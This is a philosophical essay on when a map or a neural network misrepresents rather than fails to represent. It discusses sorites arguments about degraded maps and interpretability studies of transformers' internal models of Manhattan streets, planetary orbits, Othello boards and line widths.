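| Definition | The structural correspondence helps explain a system's success, and... | Example |
|---|---|---|
| DEF1 | the system uses the states | a cricket's ultrasound cell |
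| DEF2 | the system also uses relations among the states | a bee that associates yellow with nectar |
| DEF3 | some component responds to those relations | neurons whose joint rhythm marks two features as belonging to one object |
| DEF4 | the system performs varied calculations on the states | an insect that compares a stored view of a feeding site with its current view |
| DEF5 | the system can do so without current input from the target | a rat that plans a route with its place cells |

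Morgan's claim is plausible on DEF1, since a detector succeeds only if its states correspond to the right conditions. It fails for the cricket's cell on DEF2, because changing the ratio between the two firing rates makes no difference to the cricket. The bee satisfies DEF2 because the strength of its association should match a real link between colour and food. If a child paints the flowers pink, bees that learn to seek pink will do badly once the paint is gone. But probably nothing in the bee monitors the association's strength, so the bee doesn't satisfy DEF3.

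Artiga doubts that any of the five definitions shows that using a structural match makes something a clear case of representation. The looser definitions include simple detectors or pairs of them. Systems that meet the stricter ones may be clear cases because of their extra abilities, especially the ability to plan for what is absent, rather than because of the structural match. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants structural match to separate representations from everything else. It matters less for deciding what a system has lost, because we can ask separately whether the system still uses its states and whether it still uses the relations among them.

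Suppose engineers scatter a network's town patterns at random in activation space, then retrain the later layers to output each town's county from its pattern alone. The distances between patterns no longer carry any information about geography, so the network has lost its map of the region. But each pattern still occurs for its own town, and later layers still use it as a sign of that town. If indicators count as representations, the network still represents the individual towns.

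Facchin, following Ramsey, does not accept that indicators represent, and compares them to the firing pin of a gun. The pin is there to hit the bullet when someone pulls the trigger, but nobody thinks it represents the trigger. On this view, the scattered patterns are only reliable causes of the right answers. Even so, this network differs from one whose patterns no longer depend on the town, because only this network can use its patterns to get the counties right.

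An indicator can also be wrong about the condition it indicates. If someone holds a candle under the scrambled strip while the room is at 17°, the strip may bend into the shape it normally has at 33° and turn the furnace off. If the strip represents anything, it misrepresents the room as being at 33°. But if only the furnace switch responds to the strip, it can't misrepresent 33° as closer to 17° than to 34°, because it doesn't represent how far apart temperatures are.

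## Sharp cut-off, vague boundary or degrees of representing

A map can also lose its match with the terrain gradually. Suppose a district has 100 villages and ten market towns, and one road joins each village to one of the towns. We start with a perfect map of these roads. Then, one village at a time, we erase the line from the village and draw a new one to a town picked at random from the ten. Each new line has a one in ten chance of being right, so after we have redrawn all 100 lines, about ten will be correct, which is the chance level.

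A courier uses the map to find out which town each village's road starts from. She first tries the town the map shows for that village and, if it is wrong, tries the other nine in random order. Without a map, she would try 5.5 towns on average.

| Links rewired | Correct links, on average | Match above chance | Towns tried per parcel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 91 | 0.9 | 1.45 |
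| 50 | 55 | 0.5 | 3.25 |
| 70 | 37 | 0.3 | 4.15 |
| 90 | 19 | 0.1 | 5.05 |
| 100 | 10 | 0 | 5.5 |

After ten rewirings we have a map with some mistakes. After 100, many people would say no map is left. But no single rewiring seems to turn a wrong map into no map. Philosophers call this kind of puzzle a *sorites*, from the Greek word for a heap, because taking one grain from a heap always seems to leave a heap.

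1. The untouched map represents the district's roads.
2. If a map represents the roads, it still represents them after one more rewiring.
3. So the map represents the roads after 100 rewirings.

The conclusion might be true here, whereas in the heap argument it is absurd, because a single grain is plainly not a heap. After 100 rewirings, the courier could still be using the sheet and driving to the wrong town nine times in ten because of it. So we can either reject step 2 or accept step 3.

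### A fixed level of similarity

If the cut-off is fixed, step 2 fails at one particular rewiring. Such a cut-off seems to be only a logical possibility, since none of the similarity theorists discussed so far gives a number. In *Informational versus functional theories of scientific representation*, Chakravartty (2009) describes a threshold as an option but does not adopt it.

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) uses a yes-or-no criterion, by which a network's internal state "contains" a world model if some simple function, such as a linear one, maps that state to a homomorphic image of what it models. Taken strictly, this criterion allows no mistakes. Anyone who applies it to an imperfect network has to decide how much error to tolerate, which again raises the question of a cut-off.

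The chance level is the least arbitrary place for a sharp cut-off, because a map at that level, such as a sheet of random lines, carries no information about the roads. In *Use and usability*, a review of how several fields use the word "representation", Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) remark that there would be little point in calling a state a representation of something it carries no information about, though they set misrepresentation aside in that passage.

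But where such a line falls depends on the size of the district. With 100 villages, a random sheet has 16 or more correct links about one time in 25, so we might require at least 16. With 1,000 villages, a similar standard requires about 117, which is a smaller share. A map with 13% of its links right would then fail in the small district and pass in the large one. Passing the threshold is good evidence that a match isn't luck, and a bigger map provides more of that evidence at the same accuracy. Larger networks also offer more chances for a lucky match. Landau and Keren cite a proof that the number of possible spurious correlations between activations and properties of the world grows with model size.

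A map can also carry full information and be entirely wrong, like the earlier map that showed twenty towns in reverse order. In a similar example from Baker and colleagues, someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image reaches left for things on the right, yet their visual system carries as much information as before. A cut-off based on information would therefore accept the reversed map but would not show that it is wrong.

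### A level set by the task

The required level might depend on what the map is for. An ambulance driver has time to try only one town, so a health service might demand 95 correct links. On average, the map falls below that after six rewirings, but it remains of some use to the courier until almost the end of the rewiring.

The best reason to let the task set the level is that the same amount of error can be trivial for one purpose and disastrous for another. In *Scientific Representation*, Nguyen and Frigg (2022) give the example of a 5 mm error, which is tiny in an architect's model and enormous in a model of a molecule. But they are writing about what makes a model *accurate*, and they think a model can represent its target without being accurate for any purpose.

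Some definitions, like the one Poznic formulates, require a model to reach the level of similarity before it represents at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such a definition has trouble counting a model below that level as a misrepresentation. Suppose the ambulance driver follows a sheet with 55 correct links and arrives at the wrong town. If the sheet isn't a map for her purposes, it can't have misrepresented the road to the village, even though her patient is still waiting because she trusted it. The figure of 95 is better understood as a rule about which maps are safe to use.

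A task can determine what counts as an error without setting a minimum level of match. Baker and colleagues use the task to answer the disjunction problem. They consider a brain area that responds to faces, and suppose for the sake of argument that it responds in exactly the same way to electrical outlets that look like faces. If the area's task is to help identify people, its response to an outlet is an error, regardless of what proportion of its responses are correct.

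### A vague boundary

We could also say that the line between a wrong map and no map has no exact position. Some sheets are clearly maps of the district and some clearly aren't, with borderline cases in between.

Chakravartty comes closest to this view. He expects many people to reject a supposed representation that has no relevant similarities to its target, and everyone to accept one that has many, but he finds no compelling reason to draw the line at any one place. He writes "I see no facts of the matter" about how accurate something has to be to count as a representation. But he concludes that "scientific representation" is a term of art that philosophers can define as they find useful, with or without a threshold, so he is defending a choice of definitions rather than a vague threshold.

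A vague boundary is attractive because most ordinary words have one, and because it lets us avoid saying that a single link separates misrepresentation from no representation. One theory of vagueness, *supervaluationism*, explains how we can still reason about borderline cases. It counts a statement as true if it would be true wherever we might reasonably draw the line. For a borderline sheet, "this misrepresents the district" is then neither true nor false, but "this either misrepresents the district or doesn't represent it" is true. This does change the verdict, because further measurements of a borderline sheet can't settle which it is.

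Other philosophers think the line moves with context. The courier might call a poor sheet a map when it is the only one she has, but say it is not a map when there is a better one beside it. Both remarks could be true, but following the sheet would take her to the same town in either case.

A more serious difficulty is that match alone does not settle even the cases at the two ends. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a network that almost carries out a certain algorithm but wrongly treats two inputs as the same. It is natural to say that the network misrepresents them, but it also perfectly carries out a slightly different algorithm that makes the same exception. So at the top end, something other than the match has to make the first algorithm the standard. At the bottom end, a sheet of random lines looks like a very bad map if the courier is following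 it, but like no map if it is a pattern on wrapping paper.

### Whether vagueness spoils explanations

Vague categories are often harmless in science. Doctors can cite obesity to explain heart disease even though no single gram separates obese people from everyone else. The risk also rises gradually, so the explanation doesn't depend on an exact cut-off.

Misrepresentation is different if the vague boundary depends on similarity. Suppose the map wrongly links the village of Elm to Norton, and the courier goes to Norton with a parcel for Elm. If all the other links are right, we explain her mistake by saying that the map misrepresents the road to Elm. Now suppose we also rewire 75 other links, which makes the sheet a borderline case. We would lose the explanation, because it would no longer be true that the sheet misrepresents the road to Elm. But the courier still goes to Norton because of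 the same link, and correcting it would still send her to the right town. Nothing about this mistake has changed, so the explanation should still hold.

A vague boundary in *use* is harmless. Suppose the courier gradually stops consulting the sheet and asks local people for directions instead. There may be no exact moment when it stops being her map. But as she relies on it less, it causes fewer of her mistakes, so we lose the explanation only to the extent that there are fewer mistakes for it to explain.

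### Representing by degree

If representation itself comes in degrees, we don't need a boundary. The map represents the district fully at first and a little less after each wrong link, until it no longer represents the district. The main advantage of this view is that no single link matters much.

The simplest version equates the degree of representing with the match above chance. After 70 rewirings, the map would represent the district to degree 0.3. No source discussed here defends exactly this view, but researchers talk about networks in a way that suggests something like it. Baker and colleagues describe a common practice of judging whether a layer "represents" something by how well a linear readout can recover it.

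On this version, "represents to degree 0.3" only renames the accuracy score. It also has an odd consequence for error. Let x be the match above chance, so that the map represents the district to degree x and is wrong to degree 1 − x. If a map can misrepresent a district only to the extent that it represents it, a natural measure of misrepresentation is

x(1 − x).

This is 0 for a perfect map, rises to 0.25 after 50 rewirings, and then falls back to 0. It is 0.09 after both ten and 90 rewirings, so the two maps would misrepresent the district equally, although one has about nine wrong links and the other about 81. Other formulas could peak elsewhere. But if a sheet that doesn't represent the district can't misrepresent it, the total must return to zero, so beyond some point adding mistakes will make a map misrepresent the district less.

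*The Measure Of Meaning* (Pollon 2007) defends a graded view that avoids this problem. Pollon argues that applying a concept to an object is like measuring it, and that the result can be more or less accurate. A thermometer that reads 35° in a room at 20° is very inaccurate, but it measures the room's temperature no less than an accurate one does. So the comparison supports degrees of accuracy, but leaves open whether representing has degrees too.

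We also don't need degrees to describe any single link. Cummins observes in *More about Error* that talk of getting closer to the truth tends to become talk of having more truths. The map with 37 correct links has 63 that are simply wrong, and each can send the courier to the wrong town.

A degree of representing would be more informative if it measured something besides match. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for an internal state of a language model to count as belief-like, and a state can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree:

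- *Accuracy*: its readings are mostly true on questions where we expect the model to know the answer.
- *Coherence*: its readings are consistent with each other and don't change when we rephrase a sentence.
- *Uniformity*: the same method of reading it works across subjects.
- *Use*: the model relies on it when producing text.

The other three can differ from accuracy. Herrmann and Levinstein tested readouts that classified statements as true or false from a model's activations. The readouts were right more than 80% of the time on a dataset of common facts, but only 40–60% of the time when the dataset also included negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The high score on common facts therefore did not come from a general representation of truth.

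Herrmann and Levinstein also write that it isn't worth calling a state a belief if it both represents truth poorly and makes errors that don't affect performance. This doesn't exclude a state whose errors do affect performance. They focus on true beliefs because these are easier to find, and hope to extend the method to systematically false ones later. Their degrees measure how helpful it is to think of a state as a belief, so they don't imply that a state with more errors is less about its subject.

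Reliance can also come in degrees that are independent of accuracy. Suppose a network estimates distances by combining an internal map, with a weight of 0.3, and another source of information, with a weight of 0.7. If the map makes a road 10 km too long, this adds 3 km to the estimate. A perfect map and a terrible one could both have this weight. Someone could therefore use "the map represents the region to degree 0.3" to describe how much the network relies on the map, which an accuracy score doesn't measure. But it is clearer to say that the map has a weight of 0.3, because "represents to degree 0.3" could be mistaken for a measure of accuracy.

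### All-or-nothing representing with graded accuracy

Nguyen and Frigg separate what makes a model represent its target from what makes it accurate. They imagine a shipbuilder who uses an empty barrel as a model of a ship without having seen the ship. The ship turns out to look nothing like a barrel, so the barrel is a bad model, but it is still a model of the ship. Cummins also fixes the target separately and grades only accuracy.

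On this view, the sorites argument about the rewired map is sound. The map represents the district from the first rewiring to the last, and only its accuracy falls. We can therefore explain the courier's trip to Norton in the same way throughout, which is a strong reason to prefer this view to one with a boundary in similarity.

Chakravartty objects to letting intentions alone settle what counts as a representation. If a model represented something whenever someone intended it to, calling it a "representation" would add nothing to calling it a model. His example is a model of the ether, the substance that physicists once thought carried light. The model can't be similar to the ether because the ether doesn't exist, and he thinks one could reasonably say that it represents nothing. This is a good reason to require that the target exist, but that requirement doesn't rule out the rewired map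 as a representation, since the district exists and only the links are wrong.

The most extreme version of the view also makes representing too easy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Craig Callender and Jonathan Cohen's proposal that a salt shaker can represent Madagascar if someone stipulates that it does. Like the brick whose job was to represent tomorrow's weather, the salt shaker supports no specific conclusions about its target. Even the last rewired map in the series supports such conclusions, because the courier can still read directions from its lines, however bad those directions are.

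A harder problem for the all-or-nothing view is that whatever fixes the target might be a matter of degree. Suppose 100 couriers share a perfect map and stop using it one by one, until it is only a decoration on the office wall. No single courier's stopping seems to turn the map into a decoration. So the view may need a vague boundary after all, though in the map's use or function. Vagueness there does little harm, as we saw with the courier who gradually stopped consulting her sheet.

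### What rewiring changes on each account

On a target-based account like Cummins's, the rewiring never changes whether the sheet is a map of the district, as long as the courier can read it and applies it to the district. But changing the target can change whether the same lines misrepresent anything. If she takes the sheet to a neighbouring district whose roads happen to follow the random lines, it becomes an accurate map of that district. If a game designer prints the lines on a board for an imaginary country, the lines don't misrepresent any real roads.

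Use-based accounts give the same result as long as the courier keeps following the sheet. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's test is whether her success depends on the match. After 100 rewirings she does no better than she would without a map, but corrections would still help. Each additional correct link saves her five stops on a round of one parcel to each village, at both the beginning and the end of the series.

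Shea's account also depends on the sheet's history. Two sheets could have identical random lines but different origins. One began as an accurate map, and the courier used it for many successful deliveries before we rewired it. The other came from a machine that has only ever drawn random lines. For Shea, the first can misrepresent the roads, while the second has no content, because no past success connects it or the process that made it with the roads. Cummins would treat the two sheets alike if the courier used them in the same way, and so would Gładziejewski and Miłkowski.

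On both use-based accounts, the map stops representing the roads for the courier once she gives up on it, because it no longer guides her deliveries. Suppose she gives up when fewer than half of her first tries succeed, which happens after 56 rewirings on average. The 56th rewiring then makes the difference only because of how she responds to it. If a more patient courier kept using the map, it would still misrepresent the roads for her.

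Similarly, if a network's internal map gets worse while the network is still learning, training may reduce the weight that later layers give to the map until they stop using it. Bad maps would then often go unused, so a low match score would be some evidence that the network has no map of the domain. But a network that can no longer learn cannot reduce that weight, so it will go on using a bad map.

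## Trained networks with badly wrong maps

The best-known candidate for a bad map in a trained network is a street plan of Manhattan. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on taxi routes. The map they drew from the networks' own routes was full of impossible streets. In 2026, other researchers looked inside one of those networks and found an accurate map. The two findings are compatible, because a map drawn from a network's routes need not match any map inside the network.

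### Taxi routes

Vafa and colleagues generated routes between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides, using a graph of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gives an origin and a destination, then compass directions such as "N" or "SE", then a stop symbol. The networks were transformers, the design behind most language models, and they learned only to predict the next symbol.

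One network learned from 2.9 million shortest routes. Another learned from 31 million "noisy" shortest routes, for which the researchers randomly altered street lengths to imitate traffic. A third learned from 91 million random walks, which wander before they reach the destination.

All three networks did very well by the usual measures. Their top predicted next turn was legal nearly 100% of the time, and a linear readout identified the taxi's current intersection in at least 91% of cases. The shortest-route network produced the shortest possible route for 97% of new pairs of origin and destination.

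Legal turns are weaker evidence of a map than they seem. Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect Four with seven columns and a thousand rows, in which two players drop discs until the board is full. A column stays legal until it is full, so a program that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes legal moves in more than 99% of positions.

They therefore tested longer continuations in two ways. In a street grid, going east and then north leads to the same corner as going north and then east. In the *compression* test, a network with a good map should allow the same continuations after either route. In the *distinction* test, it should allow some continuation after one route that it doesn't allow after another route leading to a different corner. A network "allows" a continuation if it gives every move in it a probability above 1%.

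| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | nearly 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest | nearly 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | nearly 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Perfect map | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The networks also produced fewer valid routes when the researchers forced detours by replacing some turns with random legal ones. With 1% of turns replaced, the shortest-route network's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%, and with 10% replaced it fell to 8%. The random-walk network still produced valid routes 97% of the time with half its turns replaced. With three-quarters replaced, its share was 74%, or 51% if each forced turn was the legal one it had ranked lowest.

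### A map drawn from the outputs

Vafa and colleagues drew the networks' maps from sampled routes for 6,400 pairs of origin and destination. Their algorithm started from the real intersections and added a false street only when a route could not be drawn without one. Even so, the map for the random-walk network had streets labelled "northwest" that ran east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers above others.

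An algorithm like this returns a map for any set of routes, whatever produced them. It would draw one for a driver who had no map and had memorised many local rules, such as "three moves into a trip to this address, turn north". So we can't conclude from the drawing that the network contains a bad map, or any map. At least four explanations are possible, and they predict different things.

| Explanation | Errors | Effect of a repair |
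|---|---|---|
| Wrong map | Different routes use the same false streets | Correcting one street improves every route that uses it |
| Many local rules | Errors need not fit any single layout | Correcting a rule helps only in the cases it covers |
| Accurate map of something else | Errors disappear when we compare the map with that other domain | Making the map more like the streets harms the original task |
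| Accurate map, but the network loses its place | Illegal turns would be legal at some other intersection | Supplying the true position makes the turns legal |

The last explanation describes the walker in Gładziejewski's example, who has a good map of New York but is wrong about where she is. Vafa and colleagues checked whether a good map plus a few errors could explain the tangled map. They took correct routes and changed directions at random as often as the network made errors. The map drawn from these altered routes looked much closer to the real one than the network's did. But this control covers only isolated errors, after which the rest of the route is still correct. A driver who has lost her place may make a series of turns that belong to other streets.

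### Lost on a good map

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) averaged the random-walk network's activations over many visits to each intersection and subtracted the overall average, which left a pattern characteristic of that intersection. On new rides, these patterns were enough to identify 99.6% of the intersections at least nine times out of ten.

They then tested whether the network uses the patterns. When the taxi was one move from its destination, they replaced the pattern for its intersection with the pattern for another intersection, from which a different move leads to the destination. In 200 such cases, the network's move was right for the new position 93% of the time. This never happened without the swap, and it happened 8% of the time when they used the patterns of random intersections.

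The network also encodes the streets. Beckmann and colleagues added an intersection's pattern, gave the network a legal move, and measured which of the 4,516 patterns grew the most. The pattern for the correct next intersection grew the most on 76.6% of the 8,934 streets they tested.

The failures occur because the 4,516 patterns are crowded into a small part of the activation space and overlap, so activating one partly activates others. The true intersection's pattern is usually by far the strongest, but it weakens when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Only 0.1% of the states in ordinary rides meet both conditions. In a test on long trips like those Vafa and colleagues used, such states made up 5.4% of the total but accounted for 57.4% of departures from the street network. In many of these failures, another intersection's pattern had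 become the strongest, and the network chose a turn that was impossible at the taxi's true location.

Supplying the true position helps, as predicted in the last row of the table. When Beckmann and colleagues added the correct intersection's pattern after every move, the share of rides that stayed on real streets rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success on detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. A network with a false map would still go wrong even when given its true position. More than a quarter of the detours failed despite the repair, though, so either the repair is imperfect or the network has problems besides losing track of its position.

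These results also change how we should interpret the compression score. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes that led to the same intersection. The network's activations correctly identified the intersection after both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. The failures came later, during the continuations. When the researchers kept the two routes fixed and moved the destination farther away, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

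The test's scoring makes this likely. A pair passes only if the network allows every move in all 30 sampled continuations. For the most distant destinations, a typical continuation had 85 moves, or about 2,550 moves across all 30. If each move independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of falling below the threshold, only about 8% of these pairs would pass.

### What the accounts say about the lost taxi

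The network's position pattern works much like the variable CURRENT_POSITION in Cummins's chess program. Later layers use the intersection it encodes as the taxi's location, so the pattern's target is the true location. When the pattern for another intersection replaces the correct one, the network misrepresents where the taxi is but represents the streets correctly. The error is unforced, because the network has a pattern for the true intersection.

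Use-based accounts agree, but we have to ask which relations the network uses. Beckmann and colleagues write that the network meets the exploitation condition in the work of Shea and Williams, and they cite their own experiment with swapped positions. By itself, that experiment shows only that the network uses its individual states. A thermostat with a scrambled strip also uses its individual states, but it doesn't use any relation among them.

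Another of their experiments is better evidence. On rides of about 30 moves, they could read the current position with 99.8% accuracy. Erasing the patterns for past positions reduced this to 14.8%, while erasing the patterns for past moves reduced it only to 99.0%. The network therefore computes the current position mainly from the positions just before it, which succeeds only if its steps from one intersection to the next match the streets.

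Beckmann and colleagues say they have no evidence that the network uses the geographical layout, although a readout from the patterns explained 98.8% of the variation in latitude and longitude at new intersections, compared with about half in an untrained network of the same design. If the network doesn't use the layout, an error in it wouldn't misrepresent the geography, just as the even spacing on an underground diagram doesn't misrepresent distances.

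The patterns in this layer group mainly by which moves are legal at each intersection and only weakly by location, so comparing the distances between them with distances on the ground would make a very good street map look poor. The grouping is useful because if the network confuses two intersections that allow the same moves, its next turn is still legal. But being useful doesn't make the grouping part of what the network represents, since it may help only by limiting the damage from noise.

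### Networks without the map

The networks trained on shortest routes are better candidates for having no map of Manhattan. Beckmann and colleagues applied the same measures to them.

| Measure | Shortest | Noisy shortest | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections identified at least 90% of the time | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections for which swapping positions usually worked | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
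| Next intersection recovered by a readout | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Error when steering the sense of direction | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |
| Success on detours | 0% | 0.2% | 63.1% |

The fourth row concerns the *goal compass*, a circular arrangement of states that encodes the direction of the destination. All three networks have one and use it. In the random-walk network, removing it cut the success rate on the longest trips from 94% to 23%, although more than 99% of the moves remained legal. So a sense of direction and knowledge of the streets are separable, and the networks trained on shortest routes have the first but show little sign of the second.

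This suggests that the networks combine local rules with the compass. Such rules could work on practised routes but fail after a detour, since a taxi on a shortest route never has to recover from a wrong turn. That would explain why a single detour is so damaging. Vafa and colleagues report a similar contrast in the board game Othello, where a network trained on randomly generated games coped with forced moves almost perfectly, while one trained on championship games failed immediately.

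The evidence for local rules is still indirect, because nobody has listed the rules. The linear readout in the 2024 study also identified the current intersection in 91% of cases for the shortest-route network, so the network's activations do contain that information. The two results may differ because Beckmann and colleagues compared the activations with an average pattern for each intersection. That comparison could fail if the activations depend heavily on something besides position, such as the destination, but a readout with carefully chosen weights could still recover the position.

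A network can also track its position without a map or a long list of rules. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment that erased the activations for past moves at each layer in turn. By layer 8, a network trained on exploration no longer needed them, which suggests that it had gathered the information into a self-sufficient internal state. Networks trained on shortest paths kept depending on the record of moves, as if they were constantly adding up their steps. One of them still did after further training on random walks.

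On a target-based account, the shortest-route network's wrong turns are errors because the training task sets a standard for its outputs. But the network misrepresents the street plan only if some of its states have the function of representing that plan, and there is little evidence of such states for most intersections. Use-based accounts lead to a similar conclusion, since swapping in another intersection's pattern rarely has the effect it should have if the network relies on a map. On either account, the network could still have accurate patches of a map around the minority of intersections where the swap does have that effect.

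### Better driving with the same map

Later networks navigate better, though not always because their maps are better. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) notes that the original networks made only one pass through their training data, which is generally too little for performance to level off. Its own networks made six passes and also learned to predict their next internal state. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that learning to predict several symbols at once improves the compression score.

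Beckmann and colleagues compared the original random-walk network with a narrower one, also trained on random walks. Both identified nearly every intersection (99.6% and 99.7%). But the narrower network stayed on real streets in 96.7% of test rides, compared with 91.5% for the original, and succeeded on 77.5% of detours, compared with 63.1%. It also confused intersections about a third as often. If we had judged the maps by the driving, we would have wrongly concluded that the narrower network's map was much better.

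### Planets without a law of gravity

A second study raises the same problem for physical laws. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with up to ten planets. It learned to predict the planets' next positions from their earlier ones, given at intervals of a week or six months. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

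According to Newton, the force between a star and a planet is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. To test whether the network had learned anything like this law, Vafa and colleagues trained it a little further to output forces. When they gave it the true forces for 1% of the observations in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They then used about 10,000 simulated systems and had a program search for a formula that fitted the network's answers.

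The program found a different formula for each of five samples. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. As a check, a simple method estimated forces from the most similar cases, using the true masses, positions and velocities. The program recovered Newton's law from those estimates in all five samples.

Three commercial language models also did badly when given a planet's positions and ten values of the force. But the prompt didn't identify the values as forces, so the models had to guess what quantity they were predicting. All three models are now several generations old.

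The five formulas are evidence against the network having learned a wrong law. If it had learned, for example, that force falls with the cube of the distance instead of the square, all five samples should have yielded that formula, much as the gazetteer network's errors all fit one wrong layout. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had separate rules of thumb for separate tasks.

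The formulas don't establish that the network contains five laws. The search program always returns some formula, and if the answers follow no simple pattern, it will find a different one in each sample. The answers also came from a network that had just learned a new task, and a small amount of further training might fail to connect a quantity the network already contains to the new output.

For their broader main test, Vafa and colleagues invented 100 small tasks whose answers were simple functions of the planets' masses, positions and velocities, and trained a fresh copy of the network on each. Across these tasks, the copies often gave similar answers for very different physical situations and different answers for similar ones. This is good evidence that the network doesn't readily learn new tasks in Newtonian terms, but it doesn't show what the original network used to predict orbits.

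### Ellipses instead of forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked inside the network, which divides each coordinate into 7,000 short intervals. Each interval starts with a random vector, so the vectors initially carry no information about which intervals are close together. After training, a linear readout from these vectors explained 86% of the variation in true position, compared with the 11% or so that a readout of this size could explain if the vectors were random. But the fine detail was missing, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds.

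This looks like a rough but recognisable map of space. Liu and colleagues think it is too rough for the network to calculate forces, which depend on distance. But the network predicts positions almost perfectly, so it must have finer information about them somewhere, perhaps in a form that a linear readout can't recover, a possibility Liu and colleagues acknowledge. The poor readout therefore shows that one set of vectors has a poor linear map, but not that the network misrepresents where the planets are.

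Liu and colleagues then trained new networks that received the coordinates directly, and varied how many past positions the networks could access. The table gives the share of variation that a linear readout explained.

| Past positions available | Forces | Shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% |

A network given only two past positions seems to calculate the force and work out the next step, as Newton would. A network given a hundred seems to fit an ellipse to the path and continue the curve, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler might have done. The networks given long histories also predicted more accurately over long periods.

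This supports reading the long-history networks as having an accurate map of the ellipse. Someone who tested them only for forces would find a mediocre match and might call it a bad representation of gravity. The 90% figure for forces is also less impressive than it seems, because every planet in this simplified data circles the same star, so its position alone determines the force on it.

The conclusion is limited because Liu and colleagues didn't intervene on the networks, so we don't know whether the networks use the orbit's shape to make their predictions. They also studied different networks from the one in the 2025 study, and that one might have used ellipses, local rules or some mixture.

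On Cummins's account, the orbit network didn't represent forces before the extra training, because nothing in it treated any state as a force. After the extra training, its outputs were supposed to give forces, and most of them misrepresented those forces. Use-based accounts imply the same about the original network unless its predictions depended on an internal estimate of force, and there is no evidence that they did. If the long-history networks do use ellipses, they represent the shapes of orbits accurately and don't represent forces, even though a readout can partly recover forces from them.

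### Keeping track of legal moves only

Vafa and colleagues tested another version of the idea that a network has an accurate map of something else. Suppose a counter on a line with positions 1 to 5 can go left, go right or stay. It can't go left from 1 or right from 5, but all three moves are legal from 2, 3 and 4. A network that must produce legal moves might therefore group the middle positions together.

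Several types of network showed signs of such grouping, both on this line and in Othello. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.63 at separating Othello positions with different legal moves, but only 0.46 at separating positions with the same legal moves. A network trained to reconstruct the board often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves.

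Such a reconstruction is wrong if the target is the board. If the underlying state only had to track legal moves, the state was right, and the error came from trying to recover more from it. On the line, a network could make only legal moves by always choosing to stay, so a perfect record of legal moves would not be evidence even of this grouping.

Grouping intersections also doesn't rule out a finer map. In Beckmann and colleagues' random-walk network, 91% of the intersection patterns were closest to the average for intersections with the same legal moves, yet almost every intersection could be identified individually. When they followed a smaller network through training, it learned which moves were legal before it could reliably tell individual intersections apart. Early in training, it may have had an accurate record of legal moves and no street map, but by the end it had both.

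### Moving a state along a curve

The orbit studies compared outputs or fitted readouts without changing any internal state. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) changed internal states in Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model's task was to predict where a line should end in text with a fixed line width. This requires keeping count of the characters in the current line, although the model's input doesn't include the number of characters in each word.

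Researchers wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the model's activations for each possible character count. The 150 averages lie in order along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. A curve or surface of this kind is called a *manifold*.

Removing those six dimensions made the model much worse at predicting line breaks but had little effect on its other predictions. The researchers then changed the model's character count in one text. The current line had 42 characters, the limit was 50, and the next word, "aluminum", needed ten more with its punctuation, so the model predicted a line break. They subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for a different one. Varying the substituted count could change whether the model predicted a line break.

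The model also uses relations along the curve. It has a similar curve for the width of the line, and parts of the network rotate one curve against the other so that each count lines up with a slightly greater width. This lets the model detect when it is approaching the limit, whatever the limit is. A set of unrelated local rules would need separate entries for different combinations of count and width, so this is strong evidence of a map, and it would qualify as one under both use-based accounts.

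The map isn't perfectly precise, and a readout from an early layer is typically off by about five characters. The model can also get its position in the line wrong. Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@", a marker that programmers' tools use when listing changes to a file, without changing the length of the line. The parts of the network that normally attend to the previous line break also attended to the marker, and the model no longer predicted the next break properly. As with the lost taxi, the arrangement of states seems fine, but the model's place in it is wrong. On a target-based account, the state misrepresents the length of the current line, which is still its target.

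### Distorting a map by degrees

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski predict that success will fall as we gradually reduce the similarity between a map and its target. Work from 2026 comes close to testing this.

Beckmann and colleagues took 400 states in which the random-walk network had located the taxi correctly late in a ride. They added the pattern for a wrong intersection at increasing strength.

| Strength of the wrong pattern | Turns illegal at the true intersection |
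|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18% |
| 1 | 42% |
| 2 | 48% |

All of these turns were legal at the intersection whose pattern they had added. Patterns in random directions produced at most 12% illegal turns at the greatest strength, so general disruption explains only a small part of the effect. In a related experiment, they weakened the true pattern in steps while adding noise, which also led to illegal moves. Both experiments varied by degrees how well the network represented its location, but left the street map unchanged.

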